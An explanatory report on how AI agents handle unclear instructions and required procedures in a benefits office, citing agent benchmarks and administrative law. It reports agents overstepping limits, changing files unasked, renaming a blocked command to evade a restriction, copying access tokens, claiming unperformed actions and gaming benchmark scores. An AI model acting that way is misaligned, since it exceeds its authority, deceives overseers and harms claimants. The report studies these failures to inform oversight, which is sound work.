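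In 100 of these tasks, which involved various software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 47% when it could not ask questions and 78% when it could. GPT-5.2 improved from 42% to 74%. Both had scored 100% with complete instructions, but only because the researchers had selected tasks the models could do. The researchers had also chosen the incomplete versions so that their trial agents always failed half of them, which makes the drop from 100% a poor guide to everyday work. The gain from asking is more informative, but it was only four to seven percentage points in tasks from a simulated company, which are closer to office work.

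*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one complete and six with something ambiguous or missing, and ran them 20,160 times in total across five models and four agent systems. The table shows whether agents finished the task and whether they respected its limits, such as access rules and required approvals. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so for the last column the researchers estimated success by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with results from the complete version of the task.

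| Instruction | Finished | Respected limits | Did both | Did both, if questions were answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Limits ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
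| Limits missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When instructions left out the goal, most runs visibly failed to finish. When they left out the limits, agents finished as often as with complete instructions, but every finished run broke a limit. Scoring agents on limits nobody had given them is harsh, but an office can face the same problem, because the work looks finished and the agent rarely asks about a limit it does not know exists.

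How often agents act correctly also depends on which part of an instruction is unclear. Ji and colleagues wrote 2,208 versions of 69 routine tasks in running software systems, such as deleting an old branch of code or restarting a service, and let agents act without confirmation. When the instruction named a unique target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more 67.9% of the time. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%. Unclear wording about the action itself lowered the rate less, because agents could often work out what to do if they knew the target. A manager who writes "deal with file 2231" is therefore probably safer than one who writes "close the old file".

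The agents in that study overstepped in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the configuration. The paper's abstract reports 55.8% to 67.8% because it counts only runs in which the agent acted. The researchers used older models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and made most of the instructions deliberately vague, so neither range predicts how often an agent will overstep in an office.

How often an agent asks questions also depends on the software around its model. The same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own Codex system and 10.5% of runs in another system, OpenCode. The choice of tasks and the test set-up may also matter. When Gulati and colleagues gave agents an optional question tool, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Pu and colleagues drew tasks from the same simulated company and recorded 87%, 79%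 and 32% for these models, respectively.

Counting questions does not show whether they were useful. *HiL-Bench* uses a score called Ask-F1, which combines precision (P), the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall (R), the share of gaps the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent cannot raise its score by asking about everything. If a task has five gaps, an agent that asks twenty questions and finds four of the gaps has a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 0.8, for a score of 0.32. An agent that asks a single good question scores 0.33, and both are low scores. In the benchmark's programming and database tasks, leading models recovered only a fraction of the performance they showed with full information.

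The weakness probably comes in part from training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, not to recognise when they need to ask one. *HiL-Bench* reports that training a mid-sized model on a reward derived from Ask-F1 improved both its questions and its task results, including in a field it had not trained on.

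### Doing more than the instruction asked

An agent can also complete the requested task and then take further actions. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) calls this overeager behaviour when the request is harmless and the agent could complete it within its scope. In one example, four programming agents received the same request to tidy up, and three deleted an old settings file.

The study covered 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* reports rates of 5.4% to 27.7% for Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, compared with 0.2% to 4.5% for OpenHands, which asks before continuing. Claude Code's rate rose from 0.0% to 17.1% when the researchers removed an explicit statement of what the user had authorised. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, suggests that the agent relied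 on that statement instead of working out the limits from the task. This is an inference from the results, but it fits Huang and colleagues' finding that unstated limits offer little protection.

Two other studies give rates of about one in five. *SNARE* (2026) found overeager behaviour in 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. SmarterArticles reports 19.2% from an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon. The similarity means little, because the rate depends on the scenarios, and *SNARE* generates its scenarios to provoke this behaviour.

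Lim and Neo tried to make their tests more realistic by continuing 100 real programming sessions with a simulated user. In one scenario, the user asked only "how" or "why" questions and never requested a change. Kimi K3 changed files anyway in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. A language model counted these cases, and a person who checked ten of its verdicts disagreed with three, all involving edits to comments or documents that did not affect how the program worked. The model's estimated precision was only 0.55, so the number of consequential changes may be much lower. In an office, though, even a change to a document can matter, and a manager who asks "why are these reviews still open?" might find that the agent has closed them.

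Developers describe similar behaviour in their own publications, including system cards, which report on a model's tests and risks. Lim and Neo quote three examples. Moonshot AI says Kimi K3 can make unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or unclear intent. Anthropic reports rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5 tried to get around restrictions, once by renaming a blocked command. OpenAI describes GPT-5.6 Sol copying access tokens to another machine to restart a stalled job that the user had only asked it to keep running. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases came from monitoring internal use, so excess initiative also occurs outside staged tests, but they do not include rates that an office could compare.

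Some apparent misreadings have other causes. In October 2026 Anthropic published a review of unintended contacts between its models and real websites. @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without submitting it, but submitted it because it wrongly expected another confirmation page. The model appears to have understood the instruction and misjudged the website. In another case, a research model could not open a practice copy of a government form, so it went to the real site and filed the form there. Anthropic says the known real-world effects of these incidents were minor.

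### Whether agents should ask more

In *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should judge agents by how well they work with people instead of how independently they operate. They say an agent with an unclear goal should ask for clarification rather than risk acting on a wrong assumption. The gains that Pu and colleagues measured support this.

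The objection to agents asking questions is that each one takes somebody's time. Pu and colleagues point out that questions interrupt people, delay work and can erode trust. If questions come too often, people may start to answer without thinking, a problem related to approval fatigue. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that studies of these systems rarely measure the burden on the people involved.

Pu and colleagues tested the trade-off by changing what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they described a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions across 300 runs and its partial-progress score rose by 16.7 points. With no description, it asked 186 questions and gained 23.3 points. When they said the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, it asked 266 questions and gained 25.6 points. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points, but the next 80 added only 2.3. On the tool-using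 tasks, GPT-5.2 gained about as much from asking as Claude Opus 4.5, but only about half as much per question.

This evidence supports asking selectively, but it does not show that frequent questions cancel the benefit of asking. Success kept rising as the model asked more, and the simulated user never became tired or careless. None of these experiments measured how real officials respond after weeks of questions.

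For the benefits office, what the agent asks about matters more than how often it asks. Answering a separate question before each of the 240 letters would take the manager forty hours, to avoid an expected loss of twelve hours. Answering one question about how to interpret the instruction for all 240 letters would take ten minutes. The manager would still have to write down that files under appeal are off limits, because an agent is unlikely to ask about a restriction it has no reason to suspect.

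## How agents depart from a required procedure

An agent can understand an instruction correctly and still carry it out in a way the law does not allow. For example, the benefits-office manager wants progress on the overdue reviews. An agent that sends the missing notices and prepares the files is working towards that, but whether it does the work properly depends on which steps it takes, in what order and on what dates.

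### A procedure as states and transitions

A procedure consists of the states a case can be in, the transitions the rules permit between them, and a condition for each transition. The periodic review in the benefits example has six states.

| State | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|
| Review overdue | The office has written to the claimant |
| Notice sent | The claimant has replied, or fourteen days have passed |
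| Reply period over | Someone has read the file and any reply |
| Evidence considered | A designated officer has decided whether to change the payment |
| Decision made | The office has sent written reasons for any change |
| Reasons sent | None; the change can take effect |

An agent takes a case through a sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. It follows the procedure if the rules permit every move between states and the condition for each move was met at the time. Testing only the final state, sₙ, can miss departures from the procedure, because many sequences end in the same state.

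Suppose the agent sends a claimant her notice on Monday, marks the case "reply period over" on Friday and suspends her payment. The suspension is also unauthorised, but this is mainly an off-procedure action because the agent had already departed from the procedure by ending the reply period ten days early. If the claimant never replies, her entry in the register will differ only in its dates from what it would have been had the agent waited.

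An agent can depart from the procedure in four ways.

| Departure | What the agent does | What the register shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped step | Suspends the payment without writing to the claimant | A suspension but no notice | The missing entry |
| Step out of order | Writes on Monday, suspends on Friday and lets the other ten days run afterwards | A notice and a suspension | The two dates |
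| Near equivalent | Sends an email where the regulations require a letter | A notice and a suspension | The type of message |
| False record | Enters "notice sent" after the letter program has returned an error | A notice and a suspension | The letter program's own log |

An officer who checks only that every file contains a notice would catch the skipped step but miss the other three departures. Substituting a near equivalent, such as an email for a letter, is the easiest departure to defend, since the email may well arrive sooner. But some claimants rarely read email, and the regulations may require a letter for that reason. Whether such a substitution makes the decision unlawful depends on the statute.

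False records also occur in tests. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) found that GPT-5, working as a customer-service agent, repeatedly said it would make a change the customer had confirmed, then never issued the tool call. If an agent in the benefits office did this, the claimant would have written assurance of a change that was never entered in the register.

### Why agents leave the procedure

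An office usually gives an agent its rules as text in the prompt, along with the manager's request and the case file. A rule such as "wait fourteen days before suspending a payment" makes an early suspension less likely but does not prevent it, because the payment system will accept a suspension command on any date.

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this problem in *Reason Less, Verify More*, using the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. The booking tools there carry out any correctly formatted request, even if the airline's policy forbids it. With a low-cost agent, 78% of the observed failures left a wrong record without an error message. The researchers added short programs that checked each proposed change against the database before it went through. The checks helped in the airline tasks but added little in the retail tasks, where the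 tools already enforce their own conditions.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a similar contrast with two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. Without extra checks, agents made a forbidden change in 19.3% of airline conversations and 0.8% of retail ones. The tasks may explain part of this gap, because Im counted a change as forbidden only when the correct response was to change nothing.

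Developers also tend to judge agents by their results. *Soteria* (2026) describes an airline task in which a customer asks to cancel two reservations. The agent, built on GPT-5.4-mini, never checked whether the customer had already flown, and it upgraded one reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation. The agent still received full credit on τ²-bench because the final database matched the expected one. Across 50 airline tasks, the same agent broke the specified rules 29 times. Training or selecting agents on such scores rewards shortcuts along with correct work.

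An agent may also fail to recognise an exception. Suppose the regulations stop the fourteen days from running while a claimant is in hospital, and her sister mentions the admission in a scanned letter. An agent that simply counts from the date of the notice will set the wrong deadline, even if its arithmetic is correct. Im found a related problem in a model that checked agents' changes before they took effect. The model rejected valid requests because the summaries it worked from left out facts such as an order's status and whether the customer had proved her identity.

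A single tool call can also carry out two steps. In the Government of Canada's guide, the service agent that closed tickets requested one transition, but the ticketing software made two.

The guide then retells the case with safeguards. The agent can only draft replies, and it cannot send final ones or change a ticket's status. A surge in volume still causes it to trigger closures, but the system detects them immediately and employees reopen the tickets. Limiting an agent's permissions may therefore not be enough if another program carries out the extra step automatically. Before an office lets an agent use a tool, it needs to find out everything that tool does when called.

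### Tests that check the final record

The best-known tests of whether agents follow a policy come from Sierra, a company that develops conversational agents. It released τ²-bench in June 2025 and τ³-bench in March 2026. In these tests, an agent receives a written policy, talks to a simulated customer, and reads or changes a database. *PolicyGuide* (2026) explains that each τ²-bench task requires the agent either to refuse a request that violates the policy or to carry out a permitted one correctly. To pass, the agent must leave the database in the right state and satisfy a set of written statements about the outcome. In the telecom tasks, the customer must do some steps on her own device, which makes the order of the work easier to see.

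The official τ²-bench set contains 50 airline, 114 retail and 114 telecom tasks, according to *Divergent Paths* (2026). *τ-Voice*, a spoken version of the benchmark, reports that GPT-5 completed 85% of 278 tasks in text. Voice agents completed only 31–51% even with clean audio, so a public body should not assume that an agent that works well in text will also work well on the phone.

In a newer, harder set of banking tasks, the agent has to find the relevant rules among roughly 700 documents before it changes an account. Barres, one of the test's developers, reports that the best success rate on a single attempt rose from 25.5% in March 2026 to 37.4% in May. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, now lists Qwen3.8 Max highest at 51.3%, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The best of these models still fails about half the time, although an agent can fail by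 missing the right document as well as by breaking a rule it has read.

### What changes when the path counts

Cao and colleagues at the travel technology company Amadeus rescored agents on the original τ-bench, running each airline and retail task four times. Under the stricter score, a success counted only if the agent followed the policy, described the policy and the customer's data accurately, had done what it said it had done, respected the customer's wishes and answered her questions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

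| Model and setting | Successes by final result | Successes without a violation | Share of successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

Mistral-Large-3 scored higher than Kimi-K2-Thinking on retail tasks when only the final result counted, but lower when the steps taken to reach it counted. An office that chose a model by the usual ranking, which is based on final results, could pick the one that breaks more rules. When the steps counted, the share of retail tasks on which GPT-5 succeeded in all four attempts (pass^k with k = 4) fell from 58% to 24%.

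The last column overstates how often agents broke procedure in the narrow sense. The researchers examined the 131 flagged airline successes by hand and found that actions the policy did not allow made up between 24% and 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were false statements about the policy or the customer's data, which are a different problem from skipping a step. False statements still matter in a benefits office, where a claimant may miss a deadline because an agent misstated it.

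GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the models tested. The manual review confirmed about 94–95% of the flagged airline cases, which suggests that few were false alarms. But it covered only the successes that GPT-5 had flagged, so it cannot show how many violations GPT-5 missed.

Other evidence suggests that a model acting as judge can miss many failures. Im ran 2,160 conversations from 90 airline and retail tasks and compared several ways of scoring them. A GPT-4.1-mini judge that read each conversation gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when asked twice, but it agreed with the test's scoring on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92.3% of the conversations that the test failed.

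Two people labelled a sample of 120 conversations and found 11 in which the agent had made a change the policy forbade. The judge passed all 11, even when given the policy document. The strongest judge model passed six of them without the policy and caught all 11 with it, but then it also failed most of the correct conversations.

The judge used by Cao and colleagues had the correct answer to each task and Im's judges did not, which may explain much of the difference in their performance. An office handling real claims will usually lack the correct answers too, because nobody has written down the right result for each claimant in advance. In Im's study, a simple rule did better than the judges. It compared whether the task called for a change with whether one had occurred, and it caught all 11 forbidden changes without using a model. Someone still had to specify which requests should lead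 to a change, and the rule could not check whether the content of a permitted change was correct.

### Problems in the policies and the tests

People who read the same policy can disagree about whether an agent followed it. Im's two labellers at first agreed on policy compliance in 65% of conversations, and this rose to 74% after they met to clarify the criterion and judged again. Much of that agreement could have arisen by chance, because both labelled most conversations as compliant. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.31. None of the automatic methods matched their final compliance labels better than a rule that called every conversation compliant.

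Under the clarified criterion, a conversation also counted as compliant if its final state complied, even if the agent had made a mistake and corrected it. That standard is reasonable for a flight booking, but it would be a poor one for a benefits decision in which the claimant should have had a chance to reply before anyone acted.

Some of the disagreement comes from the written policy. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks in which an ambiguous policy left more than one defensible answer, so a test could count a reasonable action as an error. The τ³-bench release changed 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. For these seven, it altered the customers' instructions or the expected answers but left the policy as it was. For two tasks governed by the same clause, the new version permits a workaround in one and refuses it in the other.

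*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) also lists original airline tasks with grading errors and a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price. Such faults can make an agent look better or worse than it is. Missing tasks can also make it look better. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) estimates that the τ³-bench airline tasks challenge only 31–46% of the items in the policy, depending on which model judges them, so an agent could get a perfect score without being tested on the rest.

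### A test that checks the order of steps

*AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed *SOPBench* after standard operating procedures, is a test closer to the account of procedure given above. Its 663 tasks cover a bank, a library, a healthcare provider, an online market and a motor-vehicle office (115 tasks). The agent receives the rules as text. A parallel version of the system has the same rules written as code and supplies the correct result.

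The rules come in four forms, which the researchers illustrate with the motor-vehicle office:

- A single condition: the vehicle must have valid insurance before the agent renews it.
- Several conditions at once: a person must be at least sixteen and have passed the knowledge test before booking a driving test.
- Alternatives: a person can prove her identity with a password or a social security number.
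- A chain: to renew insurance, the agent first checks that the person has a registered vehicle and then that the vehicle is currently insured.

An agent passes a task only if it takes no action whose conditions are unmet, its final database matches that of the coded version, and it makes the required checks before the action that depends on them. The researchers included the last requirement because an agent can guess correctly. For example, an agent that renews a vehicle without looking up the insurance would still produce the right final record if the vehicle happened to be insured.

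The published scores are dated because they come from models released in 2024 or soon after. GPT-4o passed 69.1% of all tasks and 80.9% of the motor-vehicle office tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 49.2% and 50.4% respectively. OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, passed 91.5% of the healthcare tasks, the only ones the researchers tested it on. Newer models would probably do better than GPT-4o. Public officials deal with complex rules and with people who try to persuade them to ignore the rules, and scores fell when the tests added either of these.

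### Harmless requests and EU law

A private company's policy is only a rough stand-in for legislation. In *EU-Agent-Bench*, Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested agents directly against EU law. They wrote 60 requests and used a language model to expand them to 600. Each request placed the agent in an EU organisation and asked for something harmless that the agent could do lawfully or unlawfully. The requests covered data protection, discrimination, consumer protection, competition, copyright and scientific misconduct. A program compared the values in the agent's first tool calls with a list of unlawful values, each with a citation to the law.

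Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rate of lawful action, at 55.3%, and Qwen3 14B the lowest, at 38.1%. GPT-4.1 scored 49.5%. The other models were Kimi K2, DeepSeek Chat v3 and two more versions of Qwen3, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026. The paper reports a gap of 27.4 percentage points between the best and worst models, but their scores in its table differ by 17.2. Those two scores also have wide margins of error, roughly nine points either way.

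The researchers designed every request so that an unlawful option was available. They also excluded attempts in which the model did not call the relevant tool, which left only about 30% of attempts in the worst category. These rates therefore do not mean that an agent breaks the law in half of its ordinary work, but they are still worrying because nobody asked the agents to do anything wrong.

The researchers then put the text of the relevant EU legislation into Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions and told it to comply. This made a negligible difference, although the margins of error were wide enough to hide a modest improvement. The result suggests that an office may not be able to control its agent by pasting the benefits regulations into the prompt. It is also consistent with Reddy and colleagues' finding that checks in code helped where the tools enforced no rules.

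EU-Agent-Bench evaluates only the agent's first response, so it cannot detect a step taken too early in a longer process. Lichkovski and colleagues compare their benchmark with eleven others, only two of which combine harmless requests, several tool calls and the law of a particular jurisdiction. Those two, LegalAgentBench and J1-Eval, both concern China. J1-Eval tests legal agents in changing simulated settings.

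### How far the scores apply to public bodies

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, asked what a test must include before a public body can learn much from it. They drew on seven theoretical perspectives, including work on bureaucracy, automation and how organisations adopt new technology. They say these yield six criteria. They set out five that they measure, and call more loosely for other metrics suited to the particular use, such as robustness.

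- *Process-based.* The test consists of tasks that are meaningful on their own and depend on one another, as the stages of a real process do.
- *Realistic.* The tasks are real work with realistic data, occur in realistic proportions, and leave out none of the preparation or follow-up.
- *Specific to the public sector.* The tasks occur in public bodies or are subject to the same requirements.
- *Cost.* The test reports how much the agent costs to run.
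- *Fairness.* The test reports whether the agent works equally well, or well enough, for different groups of people.

The requirement to include preparation and follow-up reflects past failures. Rystrøm and colleagues cite studies of the Dutch benefits scandal and of MIDAS, an automated system in Michigan, in which researchers often criticise paying too much attention to the decision itself and too little to the steps around it. A test that measures only whether an agent can tell who is eligible would repeat that mistake, because it would not show whether the agent had sent the notice or waited for a reply.

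The researchers used a language model to screen 1,304 papers on agent benchmarks (1,312 according to the methods section) against the criteria. No benchmark met all the criteria. Only eight were both process-based and specific to the public sector, covering judicial administration, climate finance, logistics and security. Cost figures appeared in 20.7% of the papers, fairness measures in 1.9%, and both in only one paper.

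To check the model's labels, the researchers labelled 54 papers themselves, with two people reading each one. The model's labels matched theirs well on cost, fairness and public-sector relevance but poorly on whether a benchmark was process-based. The model labelled 27.3% of the papers as process-based, compared with 8.8% for the human readers, so the survey probably overstates the number of process-based benchmarks. The model also labelled fewer papers as relevant to the public sector than the human readers did, so it may have missed some relevant benchmarks. Neither problem affects the main conclusion much, because a complete benchmark must report both cost and fairness, and the survey found only one that did.

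The tests described above fall short in different ways.

| Test | Setting | Source of the rules | Does it check the order of steps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and retail | Private companies | Invented company policy | No, mainly the final record |
| Cao and colleagues' rescoring | Private companies | Invented company policy | Partly, through a model's judgement of each action |
| *AgentOrca* | Five services, including a motor-vehicle office | Rules written by the researchers | Yes |
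| *EU-Agent-Bench* | Organisations in the EU | EU legislation | No, only the first response |

The tests give good evidence that agents skip required checks and that scoring by the final result can hide this. However, an agent that scores 85% on customer-service tasks could handle fewer than 85% of benefit reviews lawfully, because legislation has more exceptions than an airline policy, or more than 85%, if the office's software blocks most of the wrong steps. The scores also do not measure whether the agent makes more mistakes with claimants who write in a second language. An office would have to measure how often agents skip checks in its own process, using its own list of states and conditions.

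### Written procedure and unwritten judgement

Rystrøm and colleagues also set out a case for using agents in government. They cite work by Schmitz and by Bullock that describes public-sector tasks as clearly documented, consistently structured and repetitive. These traits make the tasks easier to automate, and good documentation may also make an agent easier to supervise. Research also finds that officials spend only a small part of their time exercising discretion and much more on administration and coordination, so an agent that took over only the routine work could still save a good deal of time.

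The case against strict adherence to procedure goes back to research on "street-level bureaucracy", the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for the work of officials who deal directly with the public. On this view, written rules never cover every case, and officials make them workable by deciding what the rules mean for each person. Suppose a claimant phones in tears to say that she cannot face the form and that her daughter will write next week. An experienced officer might treat the call as a reply and wait. The procedure has no status for such a call, so an agent would probably leave the case under "notice sent" until the fourteen days ran out.

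The test results partly support this objection. Two people with the same airline policy often disagreed about whether an agent had followed it, and τ³-bench's maintainers interpreted one clause in opposite ways for two customers. Benefits legislation probably leaves more open to interpretation than a fictional airline's policy does. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect violations of experts' unwritten norms. An agent could therefore score perfectly on every test described here and still handle the distressed claimant badly.

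Unwritten judgement varies between officers, so one may wait for the daughter's letter and another may not. Written rules protect claimants from that inconsistency. An agent that applied them the same way every time could be an improvement, but the repeated trials show that agents do not yet do so. An agent given only administrative work still exercises judgement. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that compiling evidence involves many small decisions about what to include and how to present it. If the agent leaves the phone call out of the file summary, the officer who makes the decision will never know about it.

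The benefits office could divide the work between software and people according to what must be true before a case moves to the next step. Software can check whether the letter program sent a notice and whether fourteen days have passed. An agent can safely prepare a case up to those points if the software blocks it from going further. A person should decide whether something counts as a reply, whether an exception applies and whether the evidence is sufficient. A Government of Canada guide recommends that experts occasionally do an agent's tasks by hand and compare the results, which would help the office find cases its written procedure does not cover. This works only while the office still has people who know the job, and the guide warns that relying on agents can erode those skills.

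## When a skipped step makes an official decision unlawful

When the benefits-office agent suspends a payment ten days before the claimant's deadline to reply, it breaks the regulations. The claimant can ask a court to review the suspension. The court checks whether the office acted lawfully, but does not usually decide for itself whether she should get the money. If the office acted unlawfully, the court can set the suspension aside and send the case back for a proper decision.

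Courts developed these checks for human officials, but they apply to software too. Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts the country's federal legislation, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) that automated systems must comply with the principles of legality, fairness, rationality and transparency.

### Five questions about an official act

The details vary between countries and statutes, but courts commonly ask five questions.

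A decision is unlawful if the law gave no one the power to make it. Suppose the regulations let a designated officer suspend a claimant's payment when she fails to reply, but not when her reply is incomplete. An agent that suspends her payment because a form lacks a signature has done something that the officer had no power to do either.

Only the designated officer may suspend payments. If an agent suspends them under her login, the register will show her name, but that does not prove she made or authorised the suspension.

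*Did the claimant have a chance to answer?* Someone who stands to lose a benefit normally has a right to know the case against her and respond before the office decides. The early suspension shortens her time to respond. Even if the agent waits the full fourteen days, it can deny her a fair chance to respond, for example by sending the notice to an old address or omitting the payroll record the office relies on.

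A decision-maker must consider the matters that legislation makes relevant and disregard those it rules out. If an agent's summary omits a letter about a hospital stay, an officer who relies on the summary will not consider the stay.

*Did the office give reasons?* Where the law requires reasons, they must be the ones the decision-maker actually acted on. If an officer suspended the payment because she thought no reply had arrived, an agent can easily write a convincing paragraph that blames insufficient evidence instead. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires federal agencies to explain how their agents reach decisions, and suggests recording the reasoning a model writes as it works. That record can help an investigator, but it may not reflect what caused the agent's action, and it cannot replace the officer's own reasons.

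### Officials who act for a minister

Legislation often gives ministers powers that they could not possibly exercise personally in every case. The English Court of Appeal addressed this problem in *Carltona Ltd v Commissioners of Works* (1943), where a company challenged a wartime order requisitioning its factory because an official had made it for the minister. The court upheld the order. As the barristers' chambers FTB explains in *Government Powers* (2020), the court reasoned that ministers had too many functions to attend to each one personally, and that public business would stop if they had to. The minister remains responsible for what the officials do.

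The UK Supreme Court considered the limits of this principle in *R v Adams* (2020), which concerned an order for detention without trial in Northern Ireland. A junior minister had made the order, but the court held that Parliament had intended the Secretary of State to decide personally. Parliament responded in 2023 with legislation designed to reverse the ruling retrospectively, according to Policy Exchange's *Misjudging Parliament's reversal of the Supreme Court's judgment in R v Adams*. The dispute shows that the lawfulness of a decision can depend on which minister made it.

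The Carltona principle applies to responsible officials acting under a minister's authority. An agent holds no office, and nobody can discipline it or call it to explain itself to Parliament. A department might still argue that the principle should cover agents, because they too help it get through more work than one person could do. It would take less legal risk by treating the agent as a tool used by an authorised official, who would still have to make the decision.

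### A letter nobody had decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. In December 2014 the officer handling the request entered some details into a template for bulk letters. The software produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as including interest. The officer did not read the letter before it went out.

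Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed money from his bank and paid on time. The tax office later said it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a small part.

In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges of the Federal Court of Australia thought the letter's natural meaning was that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but two of them ruled for the tax office. They held that a decision to cancel interest requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair and could make official letters less reliable, but they considered the circumstances unusual and unlikely to arise often.

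Justice Kerr disagreed. He wrote that the legal concept of a decision "cannot be static" when automated systems already make decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the letter resulted from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Kerr reasoned that a letter the officer had dictated and signed without noticing a typing error would still have been a decision. He also doubted that such cases would remain rare.

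In October 2018, the High Court refused permission to appeal because the appeal had insufficient prospects of success, so the majority's ruling stood (Campbell, 2018, *Automated ATO 'decision' letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails*).

Agents could make this situation common. Suppose an agent writes to tell a claimant that her review is closed and her payment will not change, but no officer has reached a conclusion about her case. On the majority's approach, the office may have made no decision and could reopen the review months later. Kerr's approach would protect her better, as long as nothing in the letter warned her of a mistake.

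The two approaches differ less when the agent's action harms the claimant. Under the majority's approach, the early suspension was probably not a decision. Under Kerr's, it might be one, but a court could set it aside because the claimant did not get her full time to reply.

### Statutes that let a computer decide

Parliament can avoid the problem by authorising a computer to make the decision. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011 as an example. In the United Kingdom, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 extends the Carltona principle to machines by allowing a computer to make certain benefit decisions, provided an officer is responsible for its operation.

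Australia's Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises that an automated system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. Such authority is now widespread. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*, a review by the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), covered 23 federal agencies with statutory permission to automate decisions.

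That legislation commonly refers to a "computer program". A language model is a computer program, so the wording might cover an agent, though the drafters probably had software with fixed rules in mind. An office would need legal advice on whether a particular clause covers agents. Even if it does, the clause would only determine who may decide, and the office would still have to give the claimant her fourteen days and reasons for its decision.

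### Why some breaches leave a decision standing

A breach of procedure does not automatically make a decision invalid. Courts consider how important the missing step was and whether taking it could have changed the result.

In *Project Blue Sky v Australian Broadcasting Authority* (1998), a regulator had adopted a local-content standard for television that conflicted with a trade agreement it was bound to respect. The High Court of Australia asked whether Parliament had intended a breach of that obligation to invalidate the standard. It found the breach unlawful but left the standard in force.

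In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration* (2024), the High Court of Australia asked whether the decision could realistically have been different without the error. A claimant doesn't have to prove that she would have won. The law in England and Wales is less favourable to claimants, because the Senior Courts Act 1981 normally requires judges to refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome would not have been substantially different without the error.

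The early suspension has several defects, and the office could defend some more easily than others.

| Defect | How essential was the step? | Could the office say it made no difference? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without the designated officer | Very, because the regulations give her the power | Probably not, since her likely agreement does not give the agent her power |
| The claimant lost ten days of her reply period | Probably essential, because the period protects her | Perhaps, if she had nothing to say that could have changed the result |
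| Nobody considered the evidence | Probably essential to a real decision | Perhaps, if the file held nothing that could have helped her |
| The office gave no written reasons | It depends on the regulations | Often, because a court may order the reasons and leave the decision alone |

Suppose the claimant had planned to reply on the twelfth day with payslips proving that her job began on 4 July, not 7 April. The missing days would matter because her reply could have changed the result. If she had nothing to add, the office would have a stronger argument, especially in England, that the missing days made no difference. It would still have to explain why an agent used the officer's power.

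An unlawful suspension also stops a claimant's payments. Kerr noted in *Pintarich* that many invalid decisions have practical effect until a court sets them aside. A claimant who cannot pay her rent may be unable to wait for a court to do so.

Kerr also cited Australian cases in which a public body could, in some circumstances, treat its own invalid decision as no decision and decide again without waiting for a court. In this example, the office should restore the payment, give the claimant her fourteen days and then pass the file to the officer.

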